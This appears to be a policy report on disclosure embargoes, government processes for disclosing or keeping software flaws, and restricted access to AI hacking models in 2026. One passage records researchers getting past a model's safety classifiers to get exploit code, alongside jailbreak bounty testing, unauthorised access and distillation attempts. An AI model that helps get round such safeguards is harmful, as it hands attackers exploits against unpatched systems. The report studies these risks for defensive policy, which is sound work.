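Embargoes that hold rarely make the news, because they end with an ordinary patch. The PHP team published 15 flaws between 1 July and 21 October 2026, and only PHP2Shell became known for a leak. Lorenc says Chainguard was handling hundreds of disclosures a day. Even if only a small share of those came with a real embargo, the failures journalists report must be a tiny fraction of all embargoes.

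Most of the other embargoes probably had few recipients and concerned less valuable flaws, so their success is weak evidence that a secret shared with 100 companies would hold. Some of those embargoes may also have leaked to attackers who kept quiet. The cases are good evidence of how embargoes fail, but nobody can use them to estimate p.

### From secrets to model access

The sharing formula overstates the risk of giving out access to a model. With 200 recipients and a 1% risk each, a developer should expect about two to misuse the model or lose control of an account. One such failure would expose a shared secret and end its protection for everyone, but a developer that finds the two accounts in its logs and closes them preserves the head start of the other 198 recipients.

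GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra needed about ten hours to find the WordPress flaw, so an intruder could obtain several valuable exploits even if the developer closed the account within a day. How quickly the developer notices misuse therefore matters as much as the number of recipients. The sharing formula applies again if somebody steals the model's weights.

PHP2Shell also shows that restricting access to a model does not by itself keep the flaws it finds secret. Calif found the flaw through a restricted programme, and there is no sign that anyone misused the programme's models. Details leaked through a forum post, a video and a supplier's early release, and OpenAI could not have stopped any of these by closing an account. If a developer gives 50 organisations access to a model, hundreds more may have to be told about the flaws they find.

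## Government processes for disclosing or keeping flaws

Companies that share a secret flaw before its patch comes out all want the flaw fixed. A government has mixed interests, because its intelligence agencies use unpatched flaws to break into foreign computers while other agencies defend hospitals and banks that run the same software. An equities process is a government procedure for deciding whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence or military use. ("Equities" is the officials' word for each agency's interests in the outcome.)

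### The American process

The United States has had a written process for deciding whether to disclose or keep flaws since 2010, though it was secret at first. Officials later released a heavily redacted version, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), which covered flaws that companies or foreign allies had reported to the government as well as those it had found itself. Pressure for more openness grew after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking National Security Agency (NSA) attack tools in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). In November 2017 the White House published a charter, which The Washington Times (2017) described as the first public explanation of how the government decides.

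Under the charter, an Equities Review Board decides whether to disclose or keep a flaw. Its members come from the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA takes part through Defense and the FBI through Justice. A White House official chairs the board, but the NSA, which perhaps has the most to gain from keeping flaws, runs its secretariat.

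An agency must submit a flaw if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once the maker is aware of it, even if nobody else is. The agency recommends disclosing or keeping the flaw, and the deadlines start from there:

| Step | Working days allowed |
|---|---|
| The secretariat tells the other agencies | 1 |
| Agencies with an interest agree or object | 5 |
| The agencies that disagree try to settle it | 7 |
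| The board decides | Monthly meeting, or sooner if needed |
| The government tells the maker, if it discloses | 7, where possible |

A disputed flaw can therefore take 20 working days (four weeks), plus up to a month's wait for the board. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.

The charter groups the criteria under four headings, which are defence, intelligence and law enforcement, relations with industry, and relations with other countries. Under defence, officials consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely others are to find the flaw. They also judge whether enough users would install a patch to make up for what attackers would learn from it. Under intelligence and law enforcement, they ask what the flaw could be used for and whether another method would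 achieve the same result.

If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review it every year until the government discloses it, the flaw becomes public, or something else removes the danger.

Some flaws never reach the board. Agencies can exclude a flaw used in a particularly sensitive operation, or one they must keep secret under an agreement with a company or foreign partner. A flaw can also go unreviewed because the agency lacks its technical details. In 2016, the FBI paid for a way into an attacker's locked iPhone, but it bought only the use of the method, so it said it had nothing to submit for review.

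### The British process

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its own process in 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies reviews each flaw first and sends cases it cannot settle to a board with members from other government departments. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive part of GCHQ, chairs the committee that oversees the process.

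Britain, like the United States, starts from the presumption that a flaw should be disclosed, and reviews the flaws it keeps at least once a year. Its main criteria are whether anyone can fix the problem, how much the agencies need the flaw, and how much harm it could do to British users. Britain exempts flaws in products that the maker no longer supports, and flaws that an ally put through a similar review before sharing them.

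In both countries, much of the process takes place inside an intelligence agency. Britain has a stronger outside check because the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects how GCHQ handles these decisions. Neither country gives a judge or an outsider a vote on individual flaws.

### Thirty-nine disclosures

The US government disclosed 39 flaws through its process in the 2023 fiscal year, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Twenty-nine were new submissions, and ten were flaws from earlier years that the government had reconsidered, so the annual review sometimes changes an earlier decision.

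The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but the public can't calculate what share of the total that was. The numbers of flaws that agencies submitted and excluded from review appear only in a classified report to Congress. The public appendix is also supposed to include how many of the disclosed flaws had a patch, but ODNI listed that number as unknown. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that the law called for such appendices going back to 2018, but only the one for 2023 had come out.

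The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. It did not say how long it had used those flaws before disclosing them.

Whatever the true share, the process handles very few flaws. Between May and November 2026, Anthropic alone sent maintainers about 149 reports a week, nearly four times the number of flaws the US government disclosed in a year. A board that meets monthly could not debate that many AI-found flaws one at a time.

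The White House substantially changed its cybersecurity policy in 2026, but neither its June order on AI nor its July announcement of a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI mentions the equities process. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that the White House was reorganising its cyber staff in November after a leadership shake-up. The reorganisation could change who runs the board.

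### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker run code on another machine over the network without a password. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and gathered a great deal of valuable intelligence with it, and that the agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that the exploit had been stolen.

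Microsoft published a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers released the exploit on 14 April, and the WannaCry worm, which encrypted people's files and demanded payment, began spreading on 12 May. Users had 59 days to install the patch before the worm began spreading, 31 of them before the exploit leaked. WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts.

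Critics of government secrecy, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the NSA for stockpiling such flaws. If the agency had told Microsoft years earlier, most machines would have had the fix long before 2017, and criminals would not have received a finished, reliable exploit. The NSA may not have been the only one using its exploits before the leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group was using a version of a related NSA tool in March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tool from an attack it had observed, a risk an agency takes every time it uses a secret exploit.

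But almost all of WannaCry's victims could have installed the patch. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected machines it saw ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March. Only the much smaller number of people still using Windows XP had no public patch until the attack was under way. The NSA's late warning turned what would have been a zero-day attack into an n-day attack, but many organisations did not install the patch before the attack began.

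The same sequence would be more dangerous now. In 2017, the 31 days before the leak were fairly quiet because hardly anybody could turn the patch into a reliable exploit. If attackers had had a model that could do so in hours, the danger would have begun on 14 March, when Microsoft released the patch.

### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret makes most sense if nobody else is likely to find it. In 2017, two research groups estimated how often flaws are rediscovered and got very different answers.

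*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart for the RAND research institute, used records of 207 exploits for unknown flaws, obtained from a private group that develops them, to check when, if ever, each flaw became public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's secret flaws. Over 90 days the figure was under 1%, and over the full 14 years it was more than 40%. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group found it.

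*Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws from the public bug trackers of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Between 15% and 20% had a second, independent report within a year. For Android, the figure was 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

RAND's figure is a minimum because RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it would miss another spy agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. The bug trackers mostly contain flaws that many people were hunting at the same time with similar tools and for the same rewards, and those are probably easier to find than the ones an exploit developer keeps. But the trackers also miss some rediscoveries, because people stop reporting a flaw once it has a fix. The rediscovery rate for an agency's secret flaws was probably between the two estimates, and closer to RAND's, since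 RAND studied the same kind of flaw.

The difference matters more the longer an agency keeps a flaw. If the yearly risk r stays constant, the chance that nobody else has found the flaw after t years is (1 − r)^t:

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Still secret after 1 year | Still secret after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 75% |
| 20% (top of Herr and colleagues' range) | 80% | 33% |
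| 60% | 40% | 1% |

The last row is roughly what Android's 90-day figure would mean for a flaw that stayed unfixed and faced the same risk every quarter.

Suppose a year of secret use is worth one unit to the government, and an attack by a rival who found the same flaw would do ten units of harm. Keeping the flaw secret is then worthwhile as long as the yearly risk of such an attack is below 10%. At RAND's rate of 5.7%, the expected loss is 0.57 units, so the board should keep it. At 20%, the expected loss is two units, so the board should disclose it. This calculation overstates the harm because it treats every rediscovery as hostile, whereas a friendly researcher who finds the flaw gets it fixed.

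Both studies measured rediscovery by people. The 2026 evidence on AI points to a higher rate but doesn't yet provide an annual figure. In the PHP case, three groups reported the same underlying flaw within two weeks, and a fourth company's model found it overnight after a hint. Anthropic has cited more frequent rediscovery as a reason for its shorter disclosure deadlines. Duplicates make up 23% of all entries in its ledger. Because related models produced them all, they are weak evidence that different companies' models find the same flaws. They are better evidence of what happens when a developer opens a restricted model to the public, since the new users will run the same model over the same code.

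Others could also discover many old flaws at around the same time. Human experts missed the OpenBSD flaw for 27 years, so an agency that had found it in 2010 would have been right to expect to be the only one using it for a long time. Once thousands of people can run a model that finds such flaws, the time a flaw has already stayed hidden is a poor guide to whether it will stay hidden for the next six months, and a yearly review is too slow.

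### Laws that require reports to the state

Since September 2021, companies that make network products in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The same rules restrict researchers' freedom to publish details before there is a patch, or to give them to anyone abroad except the product's maker. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, Atlantic Council, 2023) traces how these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rules were helping Chinese state hackers use more zero-days.

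The authorities also expect companies to report flaws in other people's products. After an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the severe Log4j flaw to its American maintainers in late 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report some flaws since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

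The European deadline is shorter than China's, but the duty is much narrower because it applies only to flaws that attackers are already using. A maker told of an AI-found flaw that nobody has exploited does not have to report it under this rule. Security experts still objected to an early draft in 2023, warning that governments would collect details of unpatched flaws and could misuse or lose them. Under the final law, the team that receives a report can delay passing it on for security reasons.

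In a defender-first programme, if a developer reports a flaw to a maker covered by the Chinese rule, the Chinese state should know about it within two days. Even under Anthropic's new limits, the maker has 30 days to fix a serious flaw, so the state could know about it four weeks before the deadline.

### Gold Eagle

American companies have no general duty of this kind. The government instead set up a voluntary clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which it announced on 14 July 2026. Its legal basis is a June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directed the Treasury to form a body that would stop defenders from scanning the same software twice, check reported flaws, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. The Treasury runs Gold Eagle with CISA and the Department of Defense, which the White House (2026)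 calls the Department of War.

Reports come in through VINCE, an existing online system that CERT/CC's parent institute runs at Carnegie Mellon University. A spokesman for the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that software would analyse and rank the reports before passing them to CERT/CC, which could then contact the makers. CISA says the checking stage validates reports and removes duplicates. After that, "a team of industry and government engineers" decides what to fix first, according to an official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the government also looks for flaws itself, using models that include Mythos.

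The clearinghouse supplements the usual ways of reporting flaws. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advises companies to keep using their existing disclosure programmes. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard told Cybersecurity Dive that he did not expect most people who find flaws to go to the government first, and he saw the clearinghouse as a place for flaws that need national coordination.

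Katie Moussouris, who has run disclosure programmes for many years, thought Gold Eagle could do real good if it checked reports before maintainers saw them and told everyone affected about the fix. That would relieve the bottleneck of human checking in Anthropic's scans. But she said CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. They would then wait at the clearinghouse before joining the maintainer's own queue.

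A central store of unpatched flaws is also a valuable target for attackers, so FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026) recommends strict access controls and constant monitoring. When the clearinghouse launched, it was already taking in flaws, but its administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. Greig's *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (2026) reports that, four months later, intruders got into some systems of the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The Treasury also manages Gold Eagle, though nothing connects Gold Eagle to the breach.

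### Whether intelligence agencies see the findings first

The government has not said whether the NSA or other intelligence agencies see Gold Eagle's findings before the makers do. The available descriptions also differ on the NSA's role. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the NSA director as a member of the clearinghouse, but the order only required the Treasury to consult the Defense Secretary, acting through the NSA director, when forming the clearinghouse.

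The route through CERT/CC is reassuring because CERT/CC's job is to get flaws fixed. Once the maker knows about a flaw, the flaw is no longer a candidate for secrecy under the equities charter. It is unclear whether the government could keep a flaw secret if a third party reported it to the clearinghouse before anyone had told the maker. The 2010 policy explicitly covered flaws that companies reported to the government, and neither the 2026 order nor the launch announcement rules out an equities review for such flaws. A public rule that every confirmed report goes straight to the maker would remove this uncertainty.

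Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies may hesitate to tell the government about flaws that have no fix, because it is unclear what legal protection they would get. They would be even more reluctant if they suspected that spies were reading the reports.

The NSA may not need the clearinghouse, however, because it can use the models to look for flaws itself. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reports that the agency was testing Mythos on Microsoft's software within weeks of the model's announcement. If the NSA finds a flaw that Microsoft does not know about, the 2017 charter applies as usual, including its exemptions.

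### Which criteria fit a model

A developer deciding when to open a model to the public faces some of the same questions as the equities board. The board estimates how soon someone else will find a flaw, while the developer estimates how soon attackers will have a substitute model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) draws this parallel and treats the work of selected defenders as equivalent to the maker's patch.

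AI developers could also adopt, almost word for word, the charter's question about whether enough users will install a patch. Before widening access, a developer would ask whether defenders have installed enough of the patches from the early-access period to offset what attackers gain from the model. The board's questions about detecting attacks and limiting damage correspond to questions about how well the developer's monitoring and safeguards work.

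The presumption in favor of disclosing flaws does not carry over to releasing AI models publicly. When a government tells Microsoft about a flaw, it tells the one company that can fix it, and attackers learn nothing until the patch comes out. A public release gives attackers and defenders access to the model at the same time and does not fix any flaws by itself. Giving the model, or its findings, to the people who maintain the software is closer to disclosure.

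A developer also should not give weight to a model's value for spying. The equities board has to consider this because the government is responsible for both spying and defense. If a developer did the same, it might keep a model restricted after defenders had finished, just because an intelligence agency found it useful. The board's usual questions about how widely people use a product don't help a developer much either, because the answer is the same for every model that finds flaws in nearly all software.

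### Giving the government the model first

Under the June order, developers can voluntarily give the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The government can also help choose the later partners, but the order doesn't require developers to get a licence or approval.

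Some defensive work does need government access. Outsiders can't scan classified networks, and CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* mentions reports that Mythos could break into some of the most sensitive ones within hours. Officials also know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and that would help defenders choose what to fix first. CSIS supports the 30-day review mainly as a chance to test new models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, biological and nuclear ones.

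None of this requires private defenders to wait. If attackers obtain a substitute four to seven months after a model is ready, as AISI's estimate of the lag implies, a month of government-only access uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that time. The power company and the browser maker could spend that month looking for flaws in their own products.

The equities process is also too slow for this arrangement. If the NSA found a flaw on the first day and another agency objected to disclosing it, the maker might not hear about it for four to eight weeks, and the agency could use the flaw in the meantime. By then the government's 30 days could be over and the maker might have found the flaw with its own access.

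An intelligence agency has a further conflict of interest. A model that finds old flaws could expose the ones the agency already keeps secret, so the agency benefits when software makers get the model later. No public evidence shows that the NSA has delayed anyone's access for this reason, but it helps decide which models the arrangement covers, gets to use them first and runs the secretariat that handles the flaws it finds.

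The case for giving access to the government's defenders, such as CISA and the teams that protect federal networks, is therefore much stronger than the case for a month of exclusive government access. Safety testers could have the model early without using it to search other people's software, and government defenders could start on the same day as everyone else in the first group. If the NSA takes part, a developer could require it, as a condition of access, to report every flaw it finds with the model directly to the software's maker. The order allows for this, because the framework is voluntary and already provides for limits on how the government uses the model.

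## How long exclusive access lasted in the 2026 programmes

How long exclusive access lasted depends on which event counts as its end. Glasswing partners had Anthropic's strongest hacking model to themselves for 63 days, until the company released a successor to the public on 9 June 2026 with its hacking abilities blocked. Individual researchers had to wait another 119 days to apply for a version with fewer blocks, and customers without approval still could not use one in early December.

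### Anthropic's stages

The April announcement named 12 organisations, including Anthropic itself. The other 11 were the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the device maker Apple, the chip and network suppliers Broadcom, NVIDIA and Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million of free use. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so counting from the announcement understates their head start.

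About 150 more organisations joined in June, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

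| From (2026) | Who could do what | Days until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations use Mythos Preview directly | 56 |
| 2 June | About 150 more start to join them | 7 |
| 9 June | Anyone uses Fable 5, with cyber work blocked; partners can use Mythos 5 | 3 |
| 12 June | Nobody can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | 14 |
| 26 June | About 100 US organisations start to regain Mythos 5 | 5 |
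| 1 July | Anyone uses Fable 5 again | 51 |
| 21 August | Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 | 11 |
| 1 September | Anyone looks for flaws with Fable 5.1, but cannot have it write exploits | 35 |
| 6 October | Security professionals, including individuals, apply to use Mythos 5.1 directly | 60 by 5 December |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic runs separate AI systems called classifiers alongside Fable 5. When they detect a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's tests with this fallback switched off, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks. The public therefore got a model of the same class after nine weeks, but without the ability to attack software or the full ability to defend it.

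On 1 September Anthropic loosened the block. iClarified (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 could now look for flaws for defensive purposes but still could not write exploits. Exploit-writing and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) went to the weaker Opus models, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Exclusive access to a model of this class for finding flaws therefore lasted 147 days.

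Eleven days earlier, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan had gained output-only access, which let them receive the model's findings but not prompt it. A customer of Claude Security, the scanning product, chooses code to scan, and Mythos 5 returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct use, because a malicious user can steer the model. Someone who can only receive a patch can't ask for an exploit. But a patch still shows where the flaw is, so output-only access protects other people only if nobody else runs the scanned code or the fix quickly reaches everyone who does.

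The October programme has three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real, and Anthropic aims to answer applications for it within two days. Red Team Access adds exploit development for up to 75 approved users in an organisation. Specialized Access allows testing of systems such as power grids. It is limited to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Glasswing members moved to this top tier.

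By then the restricted models were no longer clearly stronger than the public ones would be without their safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on a benchmark of multi-step attacks, while Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 also did better at rediscovering known flaws, by 81.3% to 78.3%. Ordinary customers use Opus 5.5 with the safeguards on, so in October vetted defenders' advantage over the public was mostly permission to use abilities that the safeguards block. An attacker who got past those safeguards would have had a better hacking model than the one Anthropic reserved for vetted organisations in September. The later Mythos 5.2 put the restricted line ahead again, scoring 76.3% on multi-step attacks and 89.6% on rediscovering known flaws.

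### The shutdown in June

Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order came without details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

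The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding work.

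Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 under a government order prompted by a fault in the safeguards of Fable 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 US organisations regained access first, two weeks after the order. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including the foreign ones. Partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover, so the interruption probably disrupted their work less than the dates suggest. But a developer can't guarantee a head start of fixed length if a government can interrupt access on the day it issues an order.

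### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI began with models that the public already had. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which started in February 2026, let people who proved their identity use them with fewer refusals. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the programme, but GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a smaller set of vetted companies, organisations and researchers.

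| From (2026) | Who could do what |
|---|---|
| February | Verified individuals meet fewer refusals; a few organisations use more permissive models |
| 14 April | Vetted defenders use GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| May | Vetted defenders use GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 10 August | Vetted defenders use GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| 3 September | Anyone uses GPT-6 Astra with safeguards; a small group of testers uses it for advanced cyber work |

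GPT-5.4-Cyber was the newest model of its kind for only a few weeks before GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. Its users got extra permissions and a model with some extra training, but they didn't get early access to the underlying model, because anyone could use the ordinary GPT-5.4. The nearest thing to an exclusive period was the rollout of GPT-5.6, which government officials asked OpenAI to limit to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

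The two companies also chose users differently at first. Anthropic picked organisations by the damage an attack on them could do. OpenAI wanted objective criteria and automated checks, because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Individuals could pass the first stage by photographing a government identity document. The strongest tools required a separate application form, as Willison (2026) pointed out, so OpenAI still chose who got those. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's much smaller group.

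By October the difference had shrunk. Anthropic's lowest tier also accepts individuals who provide photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic and OpenAI both want to see what approved users do with the models. Anthropic keeps these users' data for 30 days by default, and OpenAI warned that customers who don't let it keep any data might get less access.

### No end date and no patching target

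Neither company announced how long its defenders would have the restricted models to themselves. In April Anthropic expected Glasswing to "continue for many months" and promised a public report within 90 days, but it set no date for wider release, which it tied to safeguards. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for Mythos-class models, its name for Mythos Preview and its successors, was still four months away, and the company told Axios that it had no clear timeline (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

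Anthropic said it ended the first stage because its safeguards had become "robust enough for a general release". A week earlier, on 2 June, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards that were strong enough. The last tests may have finished in between. They included more than 1,000 hours of attempts by outsiders to break the safeguards for a reward. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour.

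Anthropic did not say that progress on patching played any part in its decision to release Fable 5. Less than three weeks before the public release, maintainers had patched only about 6% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If the company had waited until even half were patched, Fable 5 would probably not have come out in 2026. The release may still have been reasonable, because if the safeguards work, unpatched flaws are no more exposed after it than before. But in August Anthropic said Glasswing was meant to give defenders time "to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models reached the public or malicious actors, and it never published a measure of how much fixing would be enough.

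OpenAI also tied its release decisions to safeguards. In August it delayed Astra after finding that the model might reach "Critical", the top cyber risk level in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a high-level goal. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and said the safeguards were good enough for release. Access for advanced cyber work would go first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's programme for defenders. OpenAI gave no date for extending this access to Daybreak Blue or to everyone else.

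### A rival model within weeks

The first substitute for Mythos Preview was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI published a test of the model on 30 April, 23 days after the Glasswing announcement. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks are self-contained problems, such as working out what a compiled program does or exploiting a flaw in a website. In under 11 minutes, GPT-5.5 solved one that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours, Digital Today reports.

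GPT-5.5 was also close to Mythos Preview in a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 also finished it in three of ten, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten attempts.

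By June the public could use GPT-5.5, with safeguards. An attacker in spring 2026 therefore didn't need to break into Glasswing to use a model about as strong as Mythos Preview, because getting round GPT-5.5's safeguards would have been enough. Anthropic could not have changed this by restricting Mythos Preview indefinitely.

### How far open models lag

Open-weight models are the more serious substitute because nobody can withdraw them. AISI estimates that they lag by four months on short tasks and seven months on simulated intrusions. Both estimates are based mainly on GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it tested.

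AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts its 70 short tasks into four grades of difficulty. Eighteen are for people with technical training but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 kept pace in every grade with Opus 4.6, the Claude model from February. The comparison is weakest in the expert grade, where the threat to defenders is greatest, because that grade has only eight tasks.

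In the intrusion tests, GLM-5.2 attacked The Last Ones ten times. On average, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long task. The difference matters because a human attacker can do the planning and leave the individual steps to the model. For that attacker, GLM-5.2 may already be a good enough substitute, even if it can't finish an intrusion alone.

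Open models were also cheap. A full attempt at the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, the Claude models that performed similarly. An attempt cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse, but an attacker can partly make up for a less skilled model by making more attempts. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

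AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when an open model will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. AISI's lag implies an earlier range, August to November 2026, but for the first open model rather than for many companies.

### Kimi K3 and two kinds of attack

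Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much the length of exclusive access depends on the task. Moonshot released it as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

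That single success came from a model released 100 days after Mythos Preview was announced. The lag was therefore little more than three months, if the test is whether an open model can ever take over a small, poorly defended network by itself. The lag in reliability was longer, since by July the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. These differences are rough because each model had only ten attempts.

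The results were different for writing exploits, which the institutes also tested, using ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards an exploit. Across 41 flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

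This result is relevant to the weeks when users are installing patches, because an attacker with a published patch also starts from a known flaw. If V8 is typical of hard targets, open models in July could not yet do to browsers what Mythos Preview had done to Firefox in Anthropic's test. Web applications and badly run company networks are easier targets, and their defenders had less time. No safeguard stopped Kimi K3 from attempting both exploits and network attacks when asked.

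The July assessment was preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed only a few of the usual tests. Even so, a developer planning a window of exclusive access would do better to use separate lags for finding flaws, writing exploits and carrying out full intrusions than one figure for "cyber". Neither institute's test measures flaw-finding on its own. The short tasks include some searching for flaws, but they don't involve scanning a large, unfamiliar codebase for unknown ones, as most Glasswing partners were doing.

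### Copying and escape

In the known incidents, the only outsiders who gained access to a restricted model were the forum users who got into Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic also reported large-scale attempts at distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This may give the rival some of the model's ability, though not its weights. Fable 5's classifiers send suspected attempts to Opus 4.8. It is unclear how much distillation has shortened the open models' lag.

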